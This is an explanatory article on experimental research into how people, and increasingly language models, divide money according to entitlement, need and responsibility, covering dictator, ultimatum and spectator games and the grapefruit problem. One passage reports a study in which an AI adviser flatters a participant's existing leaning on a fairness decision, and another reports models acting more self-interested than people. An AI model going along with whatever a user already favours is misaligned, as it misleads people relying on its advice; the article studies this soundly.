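# Testing whether language models track entitlement, need and responsibility in allocation judgments

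## What does it mean for a judgment about shares to track entitlement, need and responsibility?

An allocation judgment is a decision or opinion about how to divide something between people who each have a claim to it. A judge makes one when splitting an estate, and a parent makes one when dividing a cake between two children. Economists and psychologists have studied these judgments for about fifty years, mostly by giving small, controlled cases to volunteers. More recently, researchers have begun to give the same cases to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out which facts about the claimants change the answer.

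Two people, Ann and Ben, each claim a share of $100. If nobody knows anything else about them, the obvious split is $50 each. If Ann earned the money in an afternoon's work while Ben slept, an equal split starts to look unfair to Ann. If nobody earned it but Ben has not eaten since yesterday, an equal split looks stingy to Ben. In another case, each began the evening with $100 and Ben lost his at roulette, so only Ann's $100 is left to divide. Many people would let Ann keep it, though probably fewer would if a thief had taken Ben's money.

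### Three grounds for a claim

Ann's afternoon of work gives her an entitlement, a claim to a share based on having earned it, produced it or already rightfully held it. Ben's hunger is a need, a claim based on what a person lacks for health, subsistence or another basic requirement. Need does not include what a person would merely enjoy, and a test has to separate the two because some people also take enjoyment into account. In *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, a survey of research on what people consider just, the economist James Konow (2003) asked respondents how to share six pies between two friends who are not hungry, one of whom enjoys pie twice as much as the other. Three each was the choice of 56 percent, but 40 percent gave four to the friend who enjoys pie more.

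Responsibility is the degree to which a person's gain or loss came from their own choices and not from circumstances or luck. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) distinguishes responsibility for what a person controls from responsibility for what results from their choices. The distinction matters for Ben at the roulette table because he chose to bet but did not control the ball. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used "option luck" for the outcome of a gamble that a person could have declined, such as a lost bet, and "brute luck" for all other luck, such as a theft that did not result from the victim's carelessness. He held that only inequality from brute luck calls for correction.

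These factors overlap, most of all in effort. In *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness*, Konow (1996) proposed an "accountability principle", under which a person's fair share varies in proportion to the relevant things they can influence, such as how hard they work, and not with things they can't, such as a physical handicap. Effort then counts as both entitlement and responsibility. In the 2003 survey, Konow described identical twins with the same upbringing and abilities, one of whom was more industrious and earned more; 99 percent of respondents called the difference fair. Their responses don't show which factor persuaded them, because the industrious twin presumably produced more and also chose to. Separating the two requires cases where only one is present. For example, Ann might produce twice as much as Ben because someone gave her a faster machine, or Ben might work as long as Ann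 but lose his crop to hail.

Need and responsibility can also conflict, since people sometimes go hungry through their own choices. The social theorist Jon Elster's rules, as Konow paraphrases them, are to maximize total welfare except where guaranteeing everyone a minimum requires otherwise. People who fell below the minimum through their own choices lose the guarantee, unless conditions beyond their control produced those choices. If a vignette (a short written case whose details the researcher varies) includes only "Ben is broke", readers have to guess which of these rules applies to him.

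Konow grouped the field's findings under accountability (labeled "equity" in the survey), efficiency and need. Efficiency means the size of the total, and it can change a judgment on its own. One of the survey's cases has two farmers and two tracts of land. Splitting the better tract would give each farmer 100 bushels of wheat, while giving each farmer a whole tract would yield 150 for one and 90 for the other. The government picks the unequal policy, and 62 percent of respondents called that fair.

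Konow also emphasized context, repeating an argument from *Fair and Square* (Konow, 2001) that the principles hold generally while context affects how people interpret them. One of the 2001 questions concerned a chief executive who earns $9 million a year, and its two versions did not differ in anyone's effort, need or choices. When the text added that chief executives at comparable corporations earn about the same, 70 percent called the salary fair. When it added instead that the salary was around 300 times that of the company's average worker, 43 percent did.

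### Why the judge should have no stake

Experimenters who want more than stated opinions have people divide money. In the dictator game, one person alone decides how to split a sum with another. According to Konow's survey, dictators usually give away about 5 to 25 percent on average. Because dictators keep whatever they don't give away, the gift reflects both what they think is fair and how much they would like to keep, so it is a poor measure of what they consider a stranger's fair share.

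The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum and keeps the rest if the responder accepts; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports average offers of around 40 to 50 percent of the sum, with an even split the most common. Responders almost always accept such offers, but acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 percent. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest possible amount.

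This is weaker evidence of fairness among proposers than it looks, because a greedy proposer who understands other people well would act much like a fair-minded one. If *a(y)* is the chance that the responder accepts an offer of *y* out of a total of *p*, the proposer can expect to take home *a(y) × (p − y)*. If half of responders would refuse $20 out of $100 and almost none would refuse $40, the low offer earns the proposer $40 on average and the higher one nearly $60. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often real responders refuse, proposers earn the most by offering about 40 percent or an even split.

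Giving the decision to an impartial spectator, who divides money between others and has no stake in the outcome, avoids this problem. The idea goes back to Adam Smith. Konow (2006), in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, defended it against Milton Friedman's complaint that a "fair" price is a high one to the seller and a low one to the buyer. Sellers and buyers have stakes, so their disagreement is little evidence of what a disinterested person would think. *Fair Air* (2010) calls this problem a "fairness bias" in how stakeholders interpret and apply fairness principles.

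*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical spectator experiment. Two workers complete an online task, after which one stands to receive $6 and the other nothing. A member of the general public then decides whether to move money between them, and the decision has real consequences for the workers. Since the spectator gains nothing by favouring either worker, self-interest doesn't affect the decision. But the spectator may care about efficiency, and Konow concedes that spectators may identify with one of the parties.

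The spectator also differs from someone behind John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance, which secures impartiality by having people choose a society's principles without knowing their own place in it. A spectator can know all the facts, including who worked, who is hungry and who gambled. A study of tracking requires this because people can't respond to facts that are hidden from them. When Konow added relevant information to vignettes, the average answer changed and the answers became more similar.

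### The trouble with fifty-fifty

Many of the classic experiments divide a windfall, money that nobody in the experiment did anything to earn. In that setting, as Almås and colleagues point out, an equal split is fair on every fairness view. An egalitarian, who thinks no inequality fair, divides the money evenly. A meritocrat, who accepts inequality from performance or choice but not from luck, finds no performance to reward. A libertarian, who accepts inequality from either source, finds no earlier earnings to leave in place. (The agreement ends as soon as a lottery has assigned the money to Ann, because the libertarian would then let her keep it.)

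Güth and Kocher attribute the popularity of the even split in the ultimatum game to this feature. In the 1980s, Güth and Reinhard Tietz ran experiments in which participants bid for their roles in an auction, and hardly any proposers offered an even split. Proposers had paid about twice as much for their role as responders had, and they offered roughly a third of the money.

People also split evenly when they don't know enough to do otherwise. Konow's survey cites an experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which pairs bargained over lottery tickets for prizes of different value. Pairs who knew both values tended to divide the tickets unequally, to equalise their expected winnings. When neither player knew the other's prize, they tended to divide the tickets equally. Konow concludes that equality is a special case or a fallback rather than a separate principle, though *Fair Air* lists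 it as a rule alongside accountability, efficiency and need. An equal split of a windfall can't show which account is right, because both predict it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through the dictator game 100 times, and it gave away $50 every time. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs. The $50 might reflect a commitment to equality, a meritocratic view applied where there was no merit to reward, or just a habit of answering "half". A program that printed "50" in reply to every prompt would have produced the same result in the dictator game without tracking entitlement, need or responsibility.

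### Tracking, sensitivity and level

Tracking is a change in the judgment, in the expected direction, when one of the factors changes and everything else stays fixed. So it takes at least two versions of a case to observe it. Let *s₁* be the average share that Ann receives when she earned the money, and *s₀* her average share when a lottery assigned it to her. The difference, *s₁ − s₀*, is the sensitivity of the judgment to entitlement. Its level is how equal or generous it is on average across the versions. Here are three invented judges:

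| Judge | Ann's share if a lottery assigned the money | Ann's share if she earned it | Sensitivity (points) | Average share for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Omar | 50% | 80% | 30 | 65% |
| Lena | 70% | 100% | 30 | 85% |

Omar and Lena respond equally strongly to Ann having earned the money, although Lena accepts much more inequality. Ida doesn't respond to it at all. Anyone who ran only the lottery version would think Ida and Omar agree.

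Real populations can differ in the way Omar and Lena do. Almås and colleagues compared spectators in the United States and Norway, measuring the inequality they left in place with a Gini index, which is zero when shares are equal. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians, whether luck or productivity had decided who got the $6. In both countries the index was higher when productivity was the reason, by about 20 points in the United States and about 15 in Norway, so the countries differed mostly in how much inequality they accepted overall.

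A high average rate of punishment can also hide a lack of sensitivity to how unfair a split is. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared how people and several language models punish unfair splits when punishing has a cost. The models punished more often than people did; for OpenAI's o3-mini, the odds were nearly twelve times the human odds. But people punished more as the split got worse, while the models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed about flat up to 20:10. Averaging over all the splits makes the models look strict about fairness, even though they hardly distinguished a 16:14 split from one where one person took twice as much as the other.

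Zero sensitivity isn't always a mistake, though. A convinced egalitarian deliberately gives Ann half whether or not she earned the money. A judgment can also change without tracking any of the three factors. The answers about the chief executive's salary changed a lot even though entitlement, need and responsibility all stayed the same.

### Putting the questions to a model

Researchers test models in much the same way as they test people. They state the rules in a prompt, assign the model a role (dictator, responder or spectator) and ask for a number in a format that a program can read. Models generate text partly by chance, so one answer is weak evidence of how a model usually responds. Wang and colleagues collected 100 valid answers for each role, excluding refusals and malformed replies. When they replaced an open-ended question with a list of options, the results changed significantly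 in 55 percent of the combinations of model and role. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, likewise found that some models behaved very differently when they picked from a menu instead of proposing a division.

A model can't be paid, so its stake in a dictator game is imaginary, but its choices can still be self-interested. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested a broad set of models on first-person cases and found them more self-interested than people were on matched cases. The spectator role is therefore worth using with models too.

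These details matter outside the laboratory because people increasingly use models to support decisions, as Han and colleagues observe. If an insurer or a benefits office had a model screen claims, a model with the right level but no sensitivity could pay out a sensible total to the wrong people. A model that gives advice might also go along with whatever the user already leans towards. In one conversation from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study participant consults an AI about how much of a contest winner's earnings to give the loser, when there is a 25 percent chance that the win was luck. The AI asks the participant for the smallest amount that would still acknowledge that chance. With the figure at 50 cents, the participant says that taking the winner's earnings away feels unfair, and the AI calls this a clear and consistent stance. It might have said the same to someone who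 leaned towards giving the loser half. A researcher could test this by keeping the chance at 25 percent and changing only the participant's leaning. If the recommended amount changed, the model would be responding to that leaning and not to the role of luck.

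## Does it matter who earned the money?

An even split of a windfall is fair on every view, so experimenters who want to tell people's views apart have to let somebody earn something. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran two early experiments along these lines in the 1980s. Two people bargained face to face over $14, and if they couldn't agree, one of them, the "controller", would get $12. When the experimenters picked the controller at random, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, so every controller settled for $7 when they could have had $12 by refusing to agree. In the second experiment, people won the position in a contest, and everyone knew that the winner had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly, and the controllers took $12.52 on average.

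### Winning the right to propose

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues extended the idea to the ultimatum game in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991, usually cited in the 1994 journal version). Twelve students at a time answered ten questions on current events. The top six became proposers and the other six responders, and each pair had $10 to divide. In the comparison groups, the experimenters assigned the roles at random.

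The quiz winners offered less than proposers did without the quiz (p ≈ 0.04). The experimenters also ran a version in which the proposer was a "seller" naming a price and the responder was a "buyer" who could accept or refuse it. This wording alone lowered offers, and the further effect of adding the quiz could have been chance (p = 0.21). Fewer than 45 percent of proposers offered $4 or more with both the quiz and the buyer-seller wording, compared with over 85 percent with neither.

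The quiz winners may have thought they deserved more, but a proposer in an ultimatum game also has to guess what the responder will accept, and may expect a responder who lost the quiz to accept less. Hoffman and colleagues favoured explanations based on expectations like these. They also worried about their instructions, because telling people that they have "earned the right" to a position can sound like a hint to take advantage of it.

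A more basic problem is that the effect of an earned role may not exist. In *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, Demiral and Mollerstrom (2018) ran three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, two in the laboratory and one online. They set out to study differences between men and women, but couldn't reproduce the effect in any of the three. The original experiments were small (for instance, 24 pairs played the buyer-seller version with random roles), so the failure to replicate should count for more than the original finding.

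The quiz also lowered offers in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, so guesses about their reaction shouldn't matter. With the buyer-seller wording, only 4 percent of the dictators who had won their role gave $4, and none gave $5. But Hoffman and colleagues got offers at least as low without anyone earning anything. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the dictator left behind any ten of these items. A few held only blank slips, so a recipient who got ten slips couldn't conclude that the dictator had kept the money. Of 36 dictators, two-thirds left nothing and two left $5.

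Some of the generosity in ordinary dictator games comes from people's concern about what the experimenter will think of them, which makes small gifts hard to interpret. A quiz winner who gives nothing may believe the money is rightly theirs, or may just feel that nobody could blame them for keeping money they earned.

### Earning the sum itself

In the quiz experiments, people earned their role, but the $10 still came from the experimenter. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators take an exam to earn the money they would divide. Under some conditions, 95 percent of them gave nothing. In earlier experiments with unearned money, about 40 percent of dictators shared something even when nobody could find out what they did.

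This effect is much larger, but its direction makes it hard to interpret. If the dictator earned the money, a selfish dictator and an unselfish one who believes people are entitled to what they earn would both keep everything. The case where the receiver earned the money is informative because the dictator has to give something up to respect the receiver's claim.

*Yours, Mine, and Ours* (Oxoby and Spraggon, 2004; journal version 2008) compared how dictators divided money they had earned, money the receiver had earned, and money nobody had earned. Across 168 pairs, the person earning the money took a 20-question exam drawn from graduate school admissions tests. Up to 8 correct answers earned $10, 9 to 14 earned $20, and 15 or more earned $40. When receivers took the exam, they knew beforehand that a stranger would decide how much they kept. The dictators had up to ten minutes to look through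 the same exam to see how hard it was.

All of the dictators who had earned the money themselves kept all of it. The results were very different when receivers had earned it:

| Sum to divide | Gave nothing, unearned money | Gave nothing, receiver earned it | Gave over half, receiver earned it | Most common gift, receiver earned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| $20 | 26% | 3% | 31% | 50% |
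| $40 | 11% | 0% | 63% | 75% |

No dictator gave away more than half of the money when it was unearned, whatever the sum, but most did when a receiver had earned $40. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this, since they could have kept all $40. The size of the sum doesn't explain it either, because it made no significant difference to the share dictators gave away when nobody had earned the money.

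The receivers in the $10 row had technically produced the money too, but the dictators treated them no better than people who hadn't taken an exam. A score of 8 or less was enough for the $10, and someone who guessed every answer would get about 4 right. The dictators seem to have been rewarding signs of effort, not just the fact that the money came from the receiver's side. A good score on an admissions test is also a sign of ability, though, and the dictators couldn't separate the two. An earlier experiment by Ruffle (1998) found a milder version of the pattern. Receivers who finished in the top half of a quiz brought $10 to the game and the others brought $4. Dictators gave the high scorers 45 percent on average and the low scorers 23 percent, compared with 34 percent when chance had set the sum.

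However, the dictator might have been thanking the receiver, whose work paid for whatever the dictator took home. The dictator might also have been rewarding the receiver's trust, since the receiver took a risk by working at all. Oxoby and Spraggon lean towards explanations like these and write of the dictators' "gratefulness". A spectator who gains nothing from anyone's work has nothing to be grateful for, which is another reason to prefer spectators when the question is about entitlement itself.

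### Three fairness views as formulas

The question "Who earned it?" is also vague. If two people put in the same effort but one had better equipment, that person produced more, and people disagree about whether they also earned more. Konow's *Fair Shares* (2000), in which spectators divided joint earnings, examined how far the accountability principle alone could explain the divisions. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) instead examined how many people hold each of several principles.

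Their participants were 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, worth about $50, and was randomly assigned a rate of return that would either double or quadruple whatever they invested. Each student then chose how much to invest (0, 100 or 200 kroner) in each of two games against different opponents, keeping anything they didn't invest. Afterwards they learned each opponent's investment and rate of return, and proposed how to divide what the two of them had produced together. The computer picked one proposal at random and paid it out.

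Write *q₁* and *q₂* for the two investments and *a₁* and *a₂* for the rates of return. The total to divide is *X = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂*. The fair amount *m* for player 1 is then:

- on the egalitarian view, *m = X / 2*
- on the meritocratic view, *m = X × q₁ / (q₁ + q₂)*
- on the libertarian view, *m = a₁q₁*

Cappelen and colleagues call the middle view "liberal egalitarian". Someone who holds it gives each player a share of the total that matches their share of the investment, and ignores the rates of return because nobody chose them.

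Suppose A invests 200 at a return of 4 and B invests 100 at a return of 2. A has produced 800 and B has produced 200, so there is 1,000 to divide. An egalitarian would give each of them 500. A meritocrat would give A 667 and B 333, since A made two-thirds of the investment. A libertarian would leave A with 800 and B with 200. Changing the investments and returns makes different views coincide:

| A's investment and return | B's investment and return | Total | Egalitarian amount for A | Meritocratic amount for A | Libertarian amount for A |
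|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at 4 | 100 at 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |
| 200 at 4 | 100 at 4 | 1,200 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| 100 at 4 | 100 at 2 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 100 at 4 | 200 at 2 | 800 | 400 | 267 | 400 |

In the last row, B took the bigger risk and A had the better luck, and the two cancel out exactly. The egalitarian and the libertarian therefore agree on an even split for different reasons, and only the meritocrat objects. An experimenter who ran only this case couldn't tell whether someone who chose an even split was an egalitarian or a libertarian.

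The average fair offer doesn't show which view of fairness the players hold either, because it is always half the total. In the case with 1,000 to divide, suppose both players are libertarians. A thinks it fair to offer 200 and B thinks it fair to offer 800, which averages to 500. If both are egalitarians, each offers 500, so the average is the same. This holds for any of the three views in any of the games. All the information about who believes what is in how offers change with the investments and the returns, which is their sensitivity rather than their level.

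### Separating the principle from the greed

Real players don't just propose what they think is fair, because they also want the money. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that a player who takes *y* gets satisfaction

*V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X*

Here *γ* is the weight on money and *β* is the weight that this particular player puts on fairness. The first term rises with every krone the player takes. The second is a penalty for straying from the fair amount *m*, and because the gap is squared, taking a little too much costs next to nothing while taking far too much hurts a lot. The best choice is where one more krone adds as much to the first term as it does to the penalty, which works out at

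*y = m + γX / β*

So people take what they think is fair plus an extra amount, which shrinks as they care more about fairness. Someone who doesn't care about fairness at all (*β* = 0) takes everything. According to the estimates, a player in the middle of the range who thinks half of 1,000 kroner is fair will keep about 650.

That makes it hard to work out a player's principles. Suppose A, in the example with 1,000 to divide, takes 800. A could be a libertarian taking exactly the libertarian amount, a meritocrat who cares about fairness as much as the typical player did and has added about 130 to the meritocratic share of 667, or an egalitarian who cares relatively little about fairness. In the experiment, 75 of the 96 students offered their opponents less than any of the three views called for, so there was no way to sort them one by one.

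The estimates were possible because students met different combinations of investments and returns. A greedy egalitarian takes too much by an amount that doesn't depend on who invested more, whereas a greedy meritocrat takes more when the opponent invested less. Cappelen and colleagues used patterns like this to estimate the mixture of views that best explained all 190 proposals. The best fit was 43.5 percent egalitarians, 38.1 percent meritocrats and 18.4 percent libertarians. The standard errors are between 7 and 9 percentage points, so the egalitarians' lead over the meritocrats could easily be due to chance. But removing any one of the three groups made the model fit the data much worse, and more than half of the students seem to have held a view that takes investments into account.

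They varied at least as much in how far they acted on their views. About 35 percent put so little weight on fairness that their most common choice was to offer nothing, about 35 percent acted mostly in line with what they thought fair, and the rest were in between.

A sceptic could say that the students had no fixed views and just reached for whichever principle paid best. The experimenters checked this. In games where the players had the same investment and return, every view requires an even split and there is nothing to choose between. In the other games, a student who always picked the most convenient principle could justify taking 59 percent on average instead of 50. Students actually asked for 71 percent in the games without any room for excuses and 73 percent in the rest, which is not a significant difference. I.e., they were greedy, but they were about equally greedy whether or not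 they had a principle available to cover it. (This doesn't rule out some students having picked their principles opportunistically, as Cappelen and colleagues accept.)

The method depends on the formula for *V* being roughly right. If people trade money against fairness in some other way, the estimated shares could be wrong. The results also describe only 96 students at one business school.

### Luck, merit and the cost of equalising

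Most of this method is unnecessary with spectators, because self-interest doesn't affect their choices. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) used spectators to compare the United States with Norway. The contrast between the two countries in the previous section comes from that experiment.

They paid 1,334 people to do small online tasks and recruited 1,000 spectators from each country. Each spectator decided whether to move any of one worker's $6 to a partner who had nothing, and the experimenters assigned the spectators at random to one of three treatments:

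- In the Luck treatment, a lottery had decided who got the $6.
- In the Merit treatment, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker.
- In the Efficiency treatment, a lottery had decided, and moving money destroyed half of it. A spectator who took $2 from the winner could give the loser only $1, so complete equality left the workers with $2 each.

People divided the money equally far less often when merit, rather than luck, decided who earned it. The share who did so fell from 53.5 percent in the Luck treatment to 15.3 percent in the Merit treatment among Americans, and from 78.4 to 35.6 percent among Norwegians. The cost of moving money made hardly any difference. In the Efficiency treatment, 58.1 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Norwegians still equalised, even though a third of the money was lost as a result.

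The small effect of efficiency and the large effect of merit are surprising if one thinks of people as utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit. Assuming that a dollar does more for someone who has less, utilitarians would equalise when redistribution is free and hesitate when it is expensive. They would have no reason to care whether the $6 came from a lottery or from work, but this mattered more to the spectators than the cost of redistribution.

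Because each spectator made only one choice, nobody's view is directly visible. A person who splits equally in the Luck treatment could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. But chance decided who saw which treatment, so each view should be about equally common in both groups, and Almås and colleagues could work out the shares by comparing them:

- Only egalitarians divide equally when merit decided, so their share is the proportion who divided equally in the Merit treatment.
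- Only libertarians leave everything with a lottery winner, so their share is the proportion who did that in the Luck treatment.
- Meritocrats favour the winner in the Merit treatment and not in the Luck treatment, so their share is the proportion favouring the winner in the Merit treatment minus the proportion doing so in the Luck treatment.

The subtraction works because libertarians favour the winner in both treatments and so cancel out. Hardly any American spectators gave the loser more than half, so if 15.3 percent split equally in the Merit treatment, about 84 percent favoured the winner. By the same reasoning, about 46 percent favoured the winner in the Luck treatment. The difference is about 38 percentage points, close to the published figure of 37.5 percent for American meritocrats. The Norwegian figure is 42.5 percent, which is not significantly different from the American one.

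The two countries differ in how common the other views are. Libertarians make up 29.4 percent of Americans and 13.8 percent of Norwegians, while egalitarians make up 15.3 percent of Americans and 35.6 percent of Norwegians. This explains why Americans accept more inequality than Norwegians overall but respond to merit by a similar amount. Neither libertarians nor egalitarians change their decision when merit replaces luck, so having more libertarians and fewer egalitarians would raise the inequality spectators accept by the same amount in both treatments.

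"Libertarian" is the least well supported of the labels. It covers anyone who left a lottery winner with all $6, and some of those people may just dislike interfering, or not have cared enough to move the money. Almås and colleagues accept that their libertarians are people who find the existing distribution fair, and argue that this comes close to the libertarian position on redistribution in society. They also tested whether spectators hold back from taking money because the winner is expecting it. In the main experiment, the spectators knew that the workers would never find out who had won. In a follow-up with 1,340 spectators, some read that the workers did know, and this made virtually no difference.

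### People who let the lucky keep a bit extra

The three groups leave out 18 percent of Americans and 8 percent of Norwegians. By the definitions above, most of these people must have let a lottery winner keep more than half of the money but not all of it. Someone who moves $2 of the $6 after a lottery, for example, is not an egalitarian, a meritocrat or a libertarian. The rest must have given a less productive worker the larger share, which was very rare.

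Among future business leaders this is the largest group. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran a very similar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, who took part at the end of compulsory classes. All of the students decided about three pairs of workers, one for each treatment, in random order. Using only their first decisions makes the results comparable with the earlier ones:

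| Spectators | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians (Almås and colleagues) | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8% |
| Americans (Almås and colleagues) | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 18% |
| MBA students (Preuss and colleagues) | 9.9% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

The unclassified students took as long over their decisions as everyone else and passed an attention check at the same rate, so inattention probably doesn't explain their choices. Because every student faced all the treatments, Preuss and colleagues could also look at how individuals changed their decisions. The most common pattern in the unclassified group was to take a dollar or two from a lottery winner and less, or nothing, from a winner who had performed better. About a fifth of all the students did this. These students distinguish merit from luck but don't think that losing a lottery entitles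 someone to a full half. Lena, the invented judge who gave Ann 70 percent after a lottery and 100 percent when Ann had earned the money, would belong with them. Other unclassified students took the same moderate amount from the winner in both cases, so the unclassified group includes both people who track entitlement and people who don't.

The MBA students left an average Gini index of 0.43 when a coin flip decided who earned the money and 0.61 when performance did. The pooled figures from four representative American samples are 0.29 and 0.57. The students therefore accepted more inequality in both cases, but their Gini index rose less between luck and performance, by 0.18 against 0.28. The gap between the students and the public under luck is less certain than the pooled figure suggests, because in two of the four samples, including the American one from Almås and colleagues, the public's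 Gini index was not significantly different from the students'.

The MBA students differed most clearly from the representative American sample over efficiency. When moving money destroyed half of it, the inequality that the MBA students left in place rose by 0.21, compared with 0.01 in the representative sample, which faced the same cost. That is a bigger response than in any country in a later worldwide experiment. Undergraduate business students at Cornell gave very similar results. People who care about efficiency may choose business school, or business school may teach them to care, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, describing a group of judges only as "Americans" is too coarse.

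### When the advantage is inherited

In all of these experiments, the person who holds the money either won it or worked for it a few minutes earlier. Real money often has a longer history. Suppose Ann's mother saved $100 from her wages and gave it to Ann, while Ben's mother had nothing to give. An egalitarian would still divide the money equally, and a libertarian would still leave it with Ann. A meritocrat would find the case harder to decide, because the money was earned by Ann's mother and not by Ann.

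The idea that people should have what they worked for can support either splitting the $100 equally or letting Ann keep it all. Neither Ann nor Ben did anything to earn the money. For them, having a mother with savings is luck, like winning a lottery, so they should have $50 each. But Ann's mother did earn it, and if she may spend it on anything else, she should be able to give it to her daughter. For her, taking half of the gift overrides a choice she was entitled to make.

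The formula doesn't settle whether it matters who earned the money. Suppose A's parents had put up the 200 that A invested at a return of 4. If their investment counts as A's, the meritocratic amount for A is still 667. If only A's own choices count, *q₁* is zero and B gets all 1,000, which looks absurd when B produced only 200 of it.

Inheritance can also be less visible than a gift of money. Suppose two workers work equally hard for an hour, but one produces twice as much because her parents paid for better schools. Cappelen and colleagues' meritocrat would treat the schooling like a lucky rate of return and pay the two workers equally. But in Almås and colleagues' experiment, spectators knew which worker was more productive but not why, so a spectator who gave more to the better-schooled worker would count as a meritocrat. The term "meritocrat" therefore covers people who would disagree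 about this case. Almås and colleagues list parental wealth among the accidents of birth, and say that more research is needed on how people distinguish between kinds of luck and what they count as merit.

In a test, an inheritance is a bad stand-in for either earned or unearned money. If a judge lets Ann keep the $100 she inherited from her mother, that might be because Ann already has it, because her mother earned it, or because her mother wanted her to have it.

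### Being rich and having earned it

The same care is necessary with language models, because a prompt can easily make a player rich without explaining how. "You have $1,000 and the other player has $10" describes wealth but not entitlement, and in people the two can have opposite effects. *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* reports that dictators whose starting budget had doubled through good luck gave away about 37 percent of it, compared with about 27 percent when the budget hadn't changed. Getting richer by luck made them more generous, whereas dictators who had got their money by taking an exam mostly gave nothing. If a model gave away more when its prompt mentioned a larger fortune, it would be reacting to wealth, and the result wouldn't show how it would treat money that somebody had worked for.

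People who work for money can feel that they earned it without being more likely to feel that they own it. *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour in Standard Economic Games* compared participants who were handed money with others who first did a chore, either a dull one with pipette tips or a tiring one that involved squatting. None of the 30 who were handed the money felt that they had earned it, compared with 19 and 17 out of 30 in the two chore groups. But only about a third of each group felt that they *owned* the money. A prompt that says "this money is yours" may therefore test something different from one that says "you earned this money".

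Testing whether a model tracks entitlement requires keeping the sum fixed and changing only where it came from. The dictator games that Wang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o don't do this, since nobody had earned the $100. The Luck and Merit treatments do, and they are easy to put into a prompt, with the model as a spectator. It isn't clear that anyone has run them on a language model, so it is an open question whether models treat earned money differently from money won by luck, as many Norwegian and American spectators do.

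If someone does run them, the easiest mistake would be to treat the difference between the merit and luck results as a proportion of meritocrats, as one can with a human sample. Suppose that a model favours the winner in 84 percent of runs when merit decided and 46 percent when luck did, which are roughly the American figures. Among a thousand Americans, the 38-point difference represents several hundred people who would split a lottery prize equally but let a better worker keep more. Repeated runs all sample one model, so the same percentages could come from a model that leans somewhat further towards the winner when the winner earned the money and otherwise varies at random from run to run. The experimenter could safely report the 38-point difference as the model's sensitivity to entitlement, but could not conclude from it that the model is "38 percent meritocratic".

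## Does greater need bring a larger share?

People who need something usually want it too, so a judge who gives them more of it could be responding to the need or the want. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, separated need from taste with a problem about sharing fruit between two men. They kept the numbers fixed and changed only whether the numbers described what the men needed or what they liked.

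### The grapefruit problem

Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Both men care only about getting as much of the vitamin as possible, and they can't trade afterwards.

Avocados are useless to Jones, so it makes sense to give all 12 to Smith and argue only about the grapefruit. If Jones gets *g* of them, he takes in *100g* milligrams. Smith gets 600 milligrams from his avocados and *50(12 − g)* from the remaining grapefruit, which comes to *1,200 − 50g*. Several well-known rules then give different values of *g*:

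- Utilitarians maximise the total, *1,200 + 50g*. This rises with every grapefruit Jones gets, so he should have all 12.
- Under Rawls's maximin rule, the worst-off person should be as well off as possible. Jones is worse off than Smith when *g* is below 8, and Smith is worse off when it is above 8. Jones should therefore have 8, which gives each man 800 milligrams.
- In a market where each man started with half of everything, Smith would swap the fruits one for one, because they are worth the same to him. Jones would trade away his six avocados and end up with 12 grapefruit.
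- In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the two men maximise the product of their gains over what they would have if talks failed. If each would then keep half of everything, which is worth 600 milligrams to either of them, the product is *(100g − 600)(600 − 50g)*. It is largest when Jones gets 9.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel put the problem at the end of an entrance exam for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and gave applicants five minutes to choose the most just of five divisions. Other applicants got a version about taste, in which Jones likes grapefruit enough to pay up to $1 a pound and detests avocados, while Smith likes both equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The amounts 100 and 50 are now in cents instead of milligrams.

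| Division | Jones's total | Smith's total | Chose it when the numbers were needs | Chose it when the numbers were tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of each fruit to each man | 600 | 600 | 8% | 9% |
| Jones 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 600 | 900 | 0% | 4% |
| Jones 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 800 | 800 | 82% | 28% |
| Jones 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 900 | 750 | 8% | 24% |
| Jones 12 grapefruit, Smith the avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 35% |

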